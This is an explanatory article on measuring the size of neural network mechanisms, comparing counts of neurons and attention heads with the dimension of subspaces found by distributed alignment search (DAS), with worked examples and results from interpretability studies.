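# Measuring the size of a neural network mechanism by subspace dimension instead of component count

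## Two ways to measure the size of a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine and alter the numbers inside a network while it runs, usually to explain one behavior at a time, such as how a language model makes a verb agree with its subject or carries the one in a sum. The parts of the computation that produce a behavior are its mechanism, and researchers who describe a mechanism usually also state its size.

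There are two common ways to measure the size of a mechanism. One is to count the parts of the network that the mechanism uses. The other is to treat the network's internal state as a point in a high-dimensional space and find the smallest number of dimensions an experimenter has to change in order to change the behavior. The same behavior can involve hundreds of parts but only one dimension. Researchers currently use both measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with a separate track for each, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition with the same two tracks.

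### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes for a given input are its activations. These change with the input, while the weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed afterward.

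At each token position the network keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, in which every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from the stream at one token position to the stream at another. The MLP part works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream's contents by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's width. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. Pythia-1b, a small open model often used in this research,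 has 16 layers with 8 heads and 8,192 neurons each, for a total of 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons. Its residual stream is 2,048 numbers wide.

From here on, a component is a part of the network defined by its architecture: an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Definitions vary in the literature. Mueller and colleagues, for example, call any single entry of any internal vector a neuron, whether or not a nonlinear function acts on it, so readers may need to check what a published "neuron count" includes.

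### Directions, subspaces and rotations

A site is a layer and token position where an experimenter reads or changes the activations. If a site has d activations, its state is a vector in d-dimensional space. Giving that vector coordinates requires a basis, which is a choice of d axes. The default basis at an MLP layer has one axis per neuron.

A state can also be measured along directions other than those axes. A direction is a vector **a** of length 1 that can point at any angle, and the position of a state **h** along it is the dot product **h**·**a** = h₁a₁ + h₂a₂ + … + h_d a_d. If **a** lies on an axis, this sum involves one neuron; otherwise it involves several, possibly all of them. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few chosen directions, and its dimension, k, is the number of independent directions among them. A rotation replaces one set of perpendicular axes with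 another while preserving all lengths and angles. It loses no information, since the reverse rotation recovers the original numbers exactly.

Researchers look for directions that don't align with single neurons because single neurons are often hard to interpret. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey evidence that a neuron often responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, and that models sometimes encode a concept as a direction instead. They also caution that a direction that controls a concept may be only one of several representations of it in the same network, which matters for any measurement of size.

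### Swapping part of a state

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, study grammatical agreement with pairs of prompts like these:

- "The key to the cabinet", which a competent model continues with "is"
- "The keys to the cabinet", which it continues with "are"

The first prompt is the base and the second is the source. An interchange intervention runs the network on the base but overwrites part of the state at some site with the values that part has when the network runs on the source. The rest of the computation then proceeds as normal. If the network now prefers "are" after "The key to the cabinet", overwriting that part changed the verb, which suggests that the part carried the subject's grammatical number.

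To test the guess, the experimenter writes down a causal model, a small algorithm with named variables that might describe what the network does. Here it needs one variable, Number, which is singular or plural depending on the subject and determines the verb. The experimenter performs the same swap on the algorithm, giving Number its value from the source, and compares the algorithm's output with the network's. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the causal model give the same output. An IIA of 100% over all possible swaps would mean that, as far as these interventions can show, the swapped part of the network plays the role of the variable.

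A weakness of the agreement pair is that a crude swap that copies everything from the source could also pass the test, because the causal model's prediction after the swap, "are", is also the answer to the source prompt alone. Mueller and colleagues give an arithmetic case that is harder to pass by accident. The base is "17+25=", the source is "30+47=", and the variable is the carried one, which is 1 in the base and 0 in the source. With only the carry swapped, the causal model outputs 32, which differs from both the base's answer (42) and the source's (77). The network will produce 32 only if the intervention replaces the carry and leaves the rest of the base sum unchanged.

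### Component count and subspace dimension

The component count is the number of components needed for a faithful account of one behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, make "faithful" precise as follows. Choose a set C of components and let them run normally, while holding all the others at their average activation over a dataset. Let m be the network's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, measured as the difference between their scores before the network converts scores to probabilities. Then

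faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

averaged over inputs, where M is the intact network and ∅ is the network with every candidate component held at its average. A value of 1 means that the chosen components reproduce the full preference without help from the others. The component count is the size of the smallest set that gets close enough to 1, and how close is enough is up to whoever does the counting. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues reach near-perfect faithfulness with about 200 MLP neurons.

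The subspace dimension is the smallest number of rotated coordinates that an experimenter must swap at a site in order to change one variable of the causal model. For a single direction, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, write the swap as a formula. If **b** is the state at the site on the base and **s** the state on the source, the new state is

**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**) **a**.

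The intervention sets the position along **a** to the source's value and leaves everything perpendicular to **a** at its base value. With k mutually perpendicular directions, it does the same along each one. The experimenter chooses the k that gives a satisfactory IIA, and a training procedure called distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the directions. For a variable with two values, such as singular and plural, one direction should be enough if the network represents the variable linearly.

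The two numbers measure slightly different things. A component count covers a behavior's whole route from input to output, whereas a subspace dimension belongs to one variable at one site. A behavior that involves three variables at five layers therefore has many subspace dimensions and no obvious total. Researchers can still measure both for one behavior. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues find that 18 of the 131,000 neurons and a single attention head capture most of the agreement behavior, and that the information about grammatical number passes through a one-dimensional channel of that head. The component count is small relative to the model but larger than the subspace dimension.

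### A network with two neurons

Why the numbers come apart is easiest to see in a network small enough to check by hand. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built one that computes "p and q". It takes two inputs, x₁ for p and x₂ for q, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Two hidden neurons receive the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

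h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°
h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and the network's answer is "true" if the output is above zero. The neurons are linear. The last column of the table gives the hidden state rotated back by 20 degrees.

| Input [p, q] | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Rotated back [y₁, y₂] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | [0, 0] |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | [0, 1] |
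| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | [1, 0] |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | [1, 1] |

The network gets all four inputs right. The causal model has one variable for p, one for q, and an output that is true when both are. In the table, h₁ is high when p is true and low when p is false, but neuron 1 fails a test of whether it holds p. The test uses [0, 1] as the base and [1, 1] as the source, and swaps p. The causal model then has p true from the source and q true from the base, so it outputs "true". In the network, swapping neuron 1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false".

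Whole-state patching, which swaps both neurons, works for this pair only because the source and base have the same q. With [1, 0] as the source, the causal model still predicts "true", but whole-state patching gives −0.52 because it replaces q as well as p. So neither patching neuron 1 alone nor patching both neurons is a reliable way to intervene on p.

In the rotated coordinates, y₁ equals p and y₂ equals q, so the problem disappears. Replacing y₁ in the base's [0, 1] with the source's 1 gives [1, 1]. Rotating forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, with output 0.08, "true". The same holds for every choice of base and source, so Geiger and colleagues give this alignment an IIA of 100%. Over the sixteen possible pairs, swapping neuron 1 agrees with the causal model in fifteen and whole-state patching in twelve. Swapping neuron 1 scores so high despite being the wrong alignment partly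 because "and" is false most of the time; a network that always output "false" would score twelve.

In this network, the variable p has subspace dimension 1, while the behavior has a component count of 2. Both neurons are needed, because holding either one at its average over the four inputs keeps the output below zero for every input.

### One direction, many neurons

The direction that carries p in the example is (0.94, 0.34). Squaring these entries gives each neuron's share of the direction's squared length, which is 0.88 for neuron 1 and 0.12 for neuron 2. Swapping neuron 1 nearly works because it has most of the squared length.

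In a larger network the shares can be much more even. Suppose that a direction **a** has equal weight on n neurons. The squares of its entries must sum to 1, so each entry is 1/√n, and each neuron's share of the squared length is 1/n. Suppose also that base and source differ only by an amount δ along **a**, and that the next layer responds only to the position along **a**. Swapping the one direction then moves that position by the full δ. Swapping one neuron changes its activation by δ/√n, which has weight 1/√n, so the position moves by δ/n. Swapping m neurons moves it by mδ/n. With n = 400, a single neuron produces 0.25% of the effect, and producing 90% takes 360 neurons, although the subspace dimension is 1 for every n.

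How meaningful a count of 400 is depends on where in the model it is taken. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that interacts with it, and leave the model's behavior unchanged. Such a rotation could place a direction that involves 400 coordinates along a single axis, so a count of coordinates in the stream reflects an arbitrary choice of basis. In an MLP layer, however, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would in general change what the layer computes. There, 400 neurons are 400 separate small computations whose results happen to vary together.

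A mechanism of that kind with 400 neurons and one direction is large by component count but small by subspace dimension. A single number describes everything it passes on about the variable, and no small group of its neurons changes that number much.

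## Finding a subspace and testing which variable it carries

The rotation that separated p from q in the two-neuron network was easy to find because it only had to undo the 20 degrees built into the weights. For a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so Geiger and colleagues search for it with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent, the method also used to train networks. It starts from an arbitrary rotation, measures how far the outputs after swapping are from the causal model's predictions, adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

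A successful search finds a subspace whose contents change the output as predicted, but those contents may not be the variable the experimenter had in mind. If they are some other variable, the subspace's dimension measures the wrong thing. A claim about size therefore needs both a search and tests of what the search found.

### The procedure

1. Write down a causal model that solves the task, and name the variable to look for.
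2. Choose a site. Experimenters usually run a separate search at each of several layers and token positions, since they rarely know where the network computes the variable.
3. Build pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, make the swap in the causal model and record its output as the counterfactual label. The network has no part in producing it.
4. Fix k, the number of dimensions to swap. (Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, describe a variant that learns k as well.)
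5. Train an orthogonal matrix, which is a matrix that rotates and possibly reflects the state, so that swapping k of the rotated coordinates makes the network output the counterfactual label. Only this matrix changes. The network's weights stay as they were.
6. Compute the IIA on new pairs.

In step 3, researchers often drop the inputs that the network gets wrong. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this to separate failures of the interpretation from the network's ordinary mistakes. This precaution is sensible, but it can hide the difference between what is true and what the network represents as true.

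The result of step 6 depends heavily on what counts as new. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs and other entities. They held out either some entities or some prompt wordings. Subspaces they trained in the early layers of Llama2-7B, an open language model, did not work on new entities.

### The swap and the loss

Let **h**_b and **h**_s be the states at the site on the base and the source, each with d entries. Let P be a matrix with d rows and k columns, where each column is a direction of length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, write the state after the swap as

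**h**_b + PPᵀ(**h**_s − **h**_b).

The bracket is the difference between the two states. Multiplying it by Pᵀ gives k numbers, the sizes of the difference along each of the k directions. Multiplying by P turns these numbers back into a vector with d entries, and adding that vector to the base state completes the swap. With k = 1, this is the formula for a single direction. With k = d, PPᵀ is the identity matrix, so the formula gives **h**_s, which is the same as whole-state patching.

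Geiger and colleagues train a full d × d rotation matrix. They rotate both states, exchange k coordinates and rotate back. The other d − k coordinates keep the base's values, so the choice of axes for them doesn't affect the result. Huang and colleagues therefore learn only the k directions. For a state with 4,096 entries, a full rotation has 16.8 million numbers, while 32 directions have about 131,000.

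The formula also implies that DAS finds a subspace and not a particular set of axes. Rotating the k directions among themselves replaces P with PQ, where Q is a k × k orthogonal matrix. Since (PQ)(PQ)ᵀ = PQQᵀPᵀ = PPᵀ, every swap gives the same result. When k > 1, it is therefore a mistake to interpret any single column of P on its own.

To score a candidate P, Geiger and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss. When the causal model gives one definite answer y* for each pair, the loss is

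−Σ log p(y*),

where the sum runs over the training pairs and p(y*) is the probability that the network gives to y* after the swap. A pair with p(y*) = 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a pair with p(y*) = 0.99 adds 0.01. The columns of P have to keep their length of 1 during training, because otherwise the search could lower the loss by enlarging the change to the state instead of finding a better direction. Different starting points can lead to different solutions, so experimenters run the search several times, and Geiger and colleagues report the best of three runs. Other losses are in use too. Tanyel and Ayvaz list one that rewards a larger difference between two answers' scores, and one that compares the network's whole output distribution with its distribution on the source.

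All of these losses depend only on the output. None of them contains a term for what the swapped coordinates represent.

### A network that compares pairs

The main example in Geiger and colleagues' work is a small network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z. The correct answer is "true" when (w = x) = (y = z), meaning that both pairs match or neither does. In the smaller version, each object is a random vector of four numbers, and each layer has 16 neurons. The network solves the task perfectly.

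The causal model has two variables, Left (whether w equals x) and Right (whether y equals z), and its output is "true" when the two agree. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, B) and the source is (C, D, E, F). The correct answer to both is "true". Swapping only Left makes it false, as in the source, and leaves Right true, as in the base, so the counterfactual label is "false". Whole-state patching would fail this test because it would give "true".

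Geiger and colleagues trained rotations on 640,000 such examples. Some examples swap one variable, and others swap both, each from its own source. The table gives the IIA in layer 1 for this causal model and two others, one with only the Left variable and one with only the identity of the first object. Since the labels are balanced, guessing would score about 0.50.

| Method | Left and Right | Left only | Identity of first object |
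|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, size 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| DAS, size 2 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| DAS, size 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Best group of neighboring neurons | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Neurons nearest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The sizes are easy to misread. They count dimensions per variable, so at size 8 the two variables together fill all 16 dimensions of the layer, and the perfect score is no evidence of compactness. For a size claim the interesting scores are 0.88, with one direction for each variable, and 0.97, with two. (The original caption also mentions half the size, rounded up. That is the size of the smaller subspace in a separate splitting test.)

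These are scores on the training data, although Geiger and colleagues also built 19,200 test pairs. Scoring on the training data probably matters little for this network, because a rotation of 16 dimensions has 256 entries and can't memorize 640,000 pairs. It would be a serious problem with a state of 4,096 entries and only a few thousand pairs.

The bottom two rows swap whole neurons. One method tries groups of neighboring neurons and keeps the best. The other starts from the best learned rotation, matches each rotated axis to the neuron with the largest weight in it, without using any neuron twice, and swaps those neurons. The first method scores 0.60 and the second 0.73, which suggests that the search through neighboring groups missed better ones. Testing all of the roughly 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32 would take 19 years at about one second each, against 502 seconds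 for DAS. The 0.60 may also be unreliable, because Geiger and colleagues print the same nine scores for the neighboring-group search here and in an unrelated experiment with a language model, and one set is probably a copying error. The table is still good evidence that the two comparisons do not sit in separate neurons, but it doesn't rule out an untested group of neurons.

In layers 2 and 3, the two-variable model scores between 0.50 and 0.57, presumably because the network has already merged the two comparisons into an answer. The same variable can have a dimension of one or two at one layer and no measurable dimension at the next.

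### Comparing rival causal models

All three causal models in the table solve the task, so they have to be distinguished by their IIAs rather than by the network's ordinary answers. If layer 1 still stored the first object in a form that later layers compared with the second, a rotation should have been able to swap it, but the search for one scored no better than guessing at any subspace size. The Left-only model's good score is expected because Left is one of the two variables in the two-variable model.

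Wu and colleagues run the same kind of comparison on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and Alpaca must answer yes if the amount is within the range and no otherwise. Alpaca answers correctly 85% of the time, while each of their four causal models would always answer correctly.

| Causal model | Variable | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
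|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, plus whether the amount is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two boundary models fit best. Their IIAs exceed those of a random rotation by about 0.40 and 0.36, compared with 0.10 and 0.12 for the other two causal models. The raw scores understate this difference because many swaps under the other two models leave the correct answer unchanged, which raises the IIA even for a random rotation. One of these models has an IIA of 0.72, for example, but a random rotation gets 0.60. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), which applies DAS to how language models keep track of different contexts in a text, reports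 its learned subspace only as a margin above such baselines. This seems like the right default. DAS returns k directions for any causal model, even a wrong one, so a dimension reported without an IIA and a baseline has no clear interpretation.

Wu and colleagues also check whether the learned rotation still works when the prompt changes, which tests both its robustness and which variable the subspace carries. They trained a rotation on prices from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested it on prices from 2.51 to 5.51. The highest IIA was 0.94 in training and 0.95 in the test, as expected if the subspace holds the result of a comparison rather than a particular price. They then changed the required answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". The highest IIA was 0.83, close to the original 0.86, but IIA dropped in the top few layers at the last token. The subspace there seems to mix the comparison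 with the choice of answer word, so its dimension would not measure the comparison alone.

Comparing causal models in this way can only identify the best of the models tested. Wu and colleagues note that even a model with an IIA of 100% may not be the only correct causal structure. A failed search also doesn't prove that the variable is absent. The network might represent it in a strongly nonlinear way that no rotation can isolate, or researchers may not have thought of the right causal model.

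### When the score is in between

An IIA well above the baseline but well below 1 is hard to interpret. Often the subspace carries something related to the named variable, and Li and colleagues show how to identify what it carries. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, to compute the logical formula (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each of the three parts is true half the time. They pretended not to know the formula's structure and searched for a single variable, the final output. At one site in layer 7, DAS reached an IIA of about 0.78.

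To see where the swaps failed, they drew a graph with inputs as points and a line between two inputs if swapping in both directions gave the result the causal model predicts. They looked for clusters with at least 98% of the possible lines. One cluster consisted mostly of inputs for which "o₁ and o₂" is false, and the rest were mostly inputs for which it is true. Swaps worked within each group and tended to fail between the groups because the subspace holds o₃. When "o₁ and o₂" is false, the output equals o₃, so swapping o₃ gives the same result as swapping the output.

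The 0.78 that DAS achieved fits this explanation. A swap that replaces exactly o₃ disagrees with the output model only if o₃ is false in the source and "o₁ and o₂" differs between base and source. The first condition holds half the time and the second 37.5% of the time, so the swap would agree on about 81% of pairs, which is close to the observed score. A researcher who accepted 0.78 would have reported the dimension of one input to the final step as the dimension of the whole formula's result. After Li and colleagues added "o₁ and o₂" as a separate variable, they found it with a near-perfect score at a different token position.

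### Splitting the subspace

A subspace can also have a perfect IIA and still not hold the variable. The clearest case is an experiment by Geiger and colleagues on BERT, an older language model with a state of 768 numbers per token. They fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". If the sentences contain a negation, the entailment reverses.

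The causal model has one variable for negation and one for lexical entailment, which is true if the first word entails the second. The IIA is 1.00 with 256 dimensions for each variable, taken from layer 9 at the token BERT uses for classification. It is still 1.00 for lexical entailment alone with 64 dimensions, the smallest size in the experiment. By the usual standard, the search found the variable.

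Geiger and colleagues then froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace, using half of its dimensions. The labels for this second search came from a causal model whose variable is the identity of a word. Suppose the base compares "car" with "vehicle", which "car" entails, and the source contains the word "taxi". If half of the subspace stores the second word, swapping that half should make the network compare "car" with "taxi" and find no entailment. If the subspace stored only whether entailment holds, it would contain no word identity to swap. The second search reached an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98 at every size. The subspace that had looked like a representation of entailment was what Geiger and colleagues call a "data structure" containing two word identities.

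This changes what the dimension measures. If the subspace holds the result of the comparison, the model has compared the words by layer 9, and a small subspace passes the result on. If it holds the two words, later layers still have to work out whether one entails the other, and the dimension at layer 9 doesn't measure the size of that part of the mechanism. A subspace that holds the two words still passes the ordinary test when all of it is swapped, because swapping both inputs to a computation has the same effect as swapping its result.

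The equality network gave the opposite result. When Geiger and colleagues tried to split the Left subspace to find the first object's identity, the IIA was between 0.50 and 0.51. This was expected at size 1, since one number has little room for two objects of four numbers each. But the split also failed at size 8, which has exactly enough room for both. The layer therefore seems to store the comparison and not the objects, at least not in a form that a rotation can separate.

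A true-or-false variable may need only one direction, while word identities may need many, so a large dimension for a true-or-false variable can be a hint that a split is worth trying. Nobody tried fewer than 64 dimensions in the BERT experiment, so it is unclear how small the subspace could have been.

### Other variables in the same subspace

A subspace can hold the inputs to a variable, and it can also hold the variable together with related ones. Huang and colleagues test for the second case with two scores. Take the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" as the base and a sentence about Tokyo as the source. Replacing the base's values in the continent subspace with the source's should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia", and the Cause score is the share of swaps that make the intended change. If the base is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as "French".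 The Iso score, short for isolation, is the share of swaps that leave other attributes like this unchanged.

The subspace that DAS found for continent in Llama2-7B also changed the city's time zone in 62% of swaps. The standard loss rewards changing the continent but doesn't penalize side effects, so Huang and colleagues added a term that does. With this term, the average of the Cause and Iso scores rose from 57.3% to 65.6% on new prompt wordings and from 56.5% to 60.1% on new entities. Patching the whole state scores about 40%.

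If intervening on a subspace for continent also changes the time zone, the subspace's dimension measures several attributes together, and continent alone might need fewer directions. Huang and colleagues found that larger subspaces generally have a higher Cause score and a lower Iso score, so an experimenter who increases k until the IIA is satisfactory may also be adding directions for related attributes. However, the network may represent some attributes together. Huang and colleagues had difficulty separating country from language, and latitude from longitude, with all five supervised methods they tried. If the network uses one representation for both attributes in a pair, neither has a separate dimension to measure.

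The extra term in the loss does not guarantee a good result. Li and colleagues used it to find a subspace for language in Llama-3.1-8B, and the IIA on held-out cities was only 14.3%. When they sorted the cities as in the logic task, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities formed clusters with an IIA of around 98%. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no information about language would also score well there. Only swaps between cities with different languages could show whether the subspace carries language, and most of those failed.

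### Probing for alternatives

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. Probes alone can't show that a network uses what they detect, but they can help decide between two descriptions of a subspace that interventions have already shown to matter.

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) describes such a case in three instruction-tuned language models verifying arithmetic. It used DAS to find a subspace that looked like a representation of arithmetic truth, because intervening on it could steer wrong verdicts toward right ones. But on held-out examples, a probe for the truth performed at chance and a probe for the model's own verdict was perfect, so the subspace encoded what the model was about to answer.

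A model's verdict matches the truth on every input it judges correctly, so an experiment that drops the model's errors can't distinguish the two. A researcher who wants to make a claim about truth, or about any other variable that coincides with the correct answer, needs to include some inputs that the model gets wrong.

The two descriptions support different claims about size. If a few directions represented whether a sum was correct, the network would have finished checking it by that point and passed on the result in compact form. A compact verdict is much less remarkable, since every model that answers yes or no has to represent its answer somewhere. The verdict may come from a real check of the arithmetic or from a crude bias, and the dimension is the same either way. The study also found that when the models reasoned step by step, they got better answers by bypassing the subspace. Its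 dimension therefore describes one route to the answer, not everything the models can do on the task.

The reverse mistake is to assume that the directions a probe reads are part of the mechanism. *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) studied questions about the number of days between two dates. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, a probe recovered the dates almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect). Deleting the directions that the probe used lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Deleting a learned four-dimensional subspace at the same layer lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%. The average angle between the two subspaces was 88 degrees, about as expected for two random subspaces in a state of that width. Counting the probe's dimensions would therefore have measured directions that the model hardly uses for this task.

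Fadnavis and colleagues call their learned subspace a DAS subspace, but they trained it by deleting its contents rather than swapping them between inputs. The result is good evidence that the model needs those four dimensions, because deleting random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect, and deleting the learned one did much less damage on prompts unrelated to dates. It is weaker evidence about what the dimensions carry, because deletion removes everything in the subspace at once, whereas a swap tests whether a particular value produces a particular answer.

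### A better score for another reason

The same problem arises when researchers judge a subspace by how much it improves the network's performance. Some earlier work suggested that language models reason better in other languages when the language-specific part of their middle layers is suppressed, on the theory that it acts as noise. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* on grade-school math problems in eleven languages. They built their subspaces without DAS, one of them from the average activations for each language. During generation, they weakened the part of the state inside the subspace in the middle layers and strengthened it in the upper layers.

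On Qwen2.5-7B, the edit with the best accuracy used ten dimensions and raised accuracy from 62.80% to 65.75%. But the share of responses in the language of the question fell from 99.82% to 80.58%, and the combined score, the share that were both correct and in the right language, fell from 62.62% to 53.82%. Punglia and colleagues got a similar gain in accuracy without editing the activations, by leaving each problem in its own language and switching only the worked examples and the answer cue to Chinese. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.42 points over nine languages, while the share of responses in the right language fell by 95 points. Much of the gain from the edit therefore probably came from moving the model toward a language in which it does better, rather than from removing noise from its reasoning. One edit with a single dimension did improve the combined score, by 1.60 points.

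The ten-dimensional result also doesn't measure the mechanism's size, because the method compared eleven averages, which can differ from one another in at most ten independent directions. With another construction that allows more dimensions, increasing the subspace from 10 to 100 dimensions raised the share of the difference between translations that it captured in one layer from 47.9% to 74.0%. And after Punglia and colleagues removed the subspaces completely, a newly trained classifier could still identify the language from what was left more than 99.7% of the time. A ten-dimensional edit can change which language a model answers in even though the model's information about language takes up far more than ten dimensions.

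## Choosing the dimension and reading the result

In DAS, the experimenter sets the subspace's dimension, k, before training, and the search produces k directions whether the variable needs fewer, exactly k or more. To measure how many the variable needs, the experimenter has to repeat the search with different values of k and see how the score changes.

### Sweeping over k

In a sweep, the experimenter trains a separate subspace for each of several values of k, scores each on new pairs, and reports the smallest k whose score reaches a threshold τ:

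k*(τ) = the smallest k for which IIA(k) ≥ τ.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* includes a sweep of this kind. In each prompt, an object such as a cup has one color in reality and another in a painting, and the prompt ends by mentioning the object again. The experimenters trained subspaces at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, so that swapping them at the object's token would make the model name the color from the painting. The table gives the share of held-out prompts on which the swap worked.

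| Subspace | Answers with the painting's color |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 0.583 |
| DAS, k = 1 | 0.883 |
| DAS, k = 2 | 0.967 |
| DAS, k = 4, 8 or 16 | 1.000 |

The dimension is 1 at a threshold of 0.85 and 2 at 0.95. At 0.99 it is 4, or possibly 3, which isn't in the table. The dimension also depends on the threshold for the equality network, which scores 0.88 with one direction and 0.97 with two. An experimenter who chooses the threshold after seeing the curve is therefore also choosing the dimension.

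These scores come from one random seed. Over three seeds, a single direction scored between 0.88 and 1.00 with an average of 0.96, so the other two runs must have been nearly perfect with k = 1. The scores in the table are consistent with a test set of 60 prompts (35, 53, 58 and 60 successes). If that was the size, the gap between two directions and four is only two prompts. The sweep is good evidence that a few directions are enough in a state of 2,048 numbers, but weak evidence for exactly how many are needed.

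A fixed threshold can also be out of reach. Alpaca answers the price question correctly only 85% of the time, and its errors limit the IIA at any k. One solution is to measure progress from a random subspace's score r to the best score c in the sweep:

[IIA(k) − r] / (c − r).

In Qwen2.5-3B, one direction covers 72% of that range and two cover 92%.

### The smallest k and the best k

Some researchers report the k with the highest score instead of the smallest k that is good enough. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, did this for correctness, meaning whether an answer is right or wrong. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and tried nine values of k from 1 to 32 in five models. Their score is the AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows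 some of their results.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 32 | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.735 | 5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.779 | 0.750 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.935 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 | 0.919 | 0.906 | 3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.894 | 3 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that at most five dimensions carry the effect, but the differences in score between subspace sizes seem too small to support that count. A one-dimensional subspace scores within 0.011 of the best in every model, while the AUC of a simple probe on the same questions varied by 0.01 to 0.04 between subsets of the data. Choosing the smallest dimension that scores within 0.02 of the best would give 1 for all five models, as expected for a variable with two values.

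The decline by k = 32 is not evidence of compactness either, because a 32-dimensional subspace can contain the best three-dimensional one and all its information. More likely, the classifier has started to fit noise in the extra dimensions. Cho and colleagues explain a similar decline this way in a sweep without interventions.

A more basic problem with reading this sweep as the size of a mechanism is that Cho and colleagues applied DAS to stored activations, and the swap had to flip a classifier's prediction, not the language model's answer. The sweep therefore measures how many dimensions a classifier needs to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the model could use more or fewer. In another experiment, they ran the model and moved its state along a single direction, which changed Qwen2-7B's error rate from 0.61 at one extreme to 0.52 at the other. This is evidence that the direction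 affects answers but, as they point out, any number of other directions could affect them too.

### Learning the boundary

Testing every k is slow. Alpaca's state has 4,096 numbers, and each search took Wu and colleagues about an hour and a half on one GPU, so trying every k at a single site would take more than eight months. Experimenters therefore try a few values and may miss the smallest one that works.

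Boundless DAS, the variant that Wu and colleagues introduced, learns k together with the rotation. It numbers the rotated coordinates from 1 to d and assigns each variable the coordinates between two boundaries. Gradient descent can't adjust a sharp boundary, because moving it from 300.2 to 300.3 changes nothing about the swap. Wu and colleagues therefore use a soft mask, which gives coordinate i a weight between 0 and 1:

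Mᵢ = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here b₁ and b₂ are the variable's two boundaries, σ is the sigmoid function, and β is a temperature that controls how gradual the edges are. After the swap, rotated coordinate i has the value

(1 − Mᵢ) × (base value) + Mᵢ × (source value).

Suppose the boundaries are 0 and 300. With β = 50, coordinate 150 has a weight of 0.91, coordinate 300 has 0.50 and coordinate 400 has 0.12. Moving the upper boundary slightly changes all three weights a little, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the boundary. With β = 0.1, every coordinate up to 299 has a weight close to 1, and every coordinate from 301 on has one close to 0. Wu and colleagues lower β from 50 to 0.1 during training, a procedure called annealing. For the final test they round all weights to 0 or 1, so the swap is an ordinary one.

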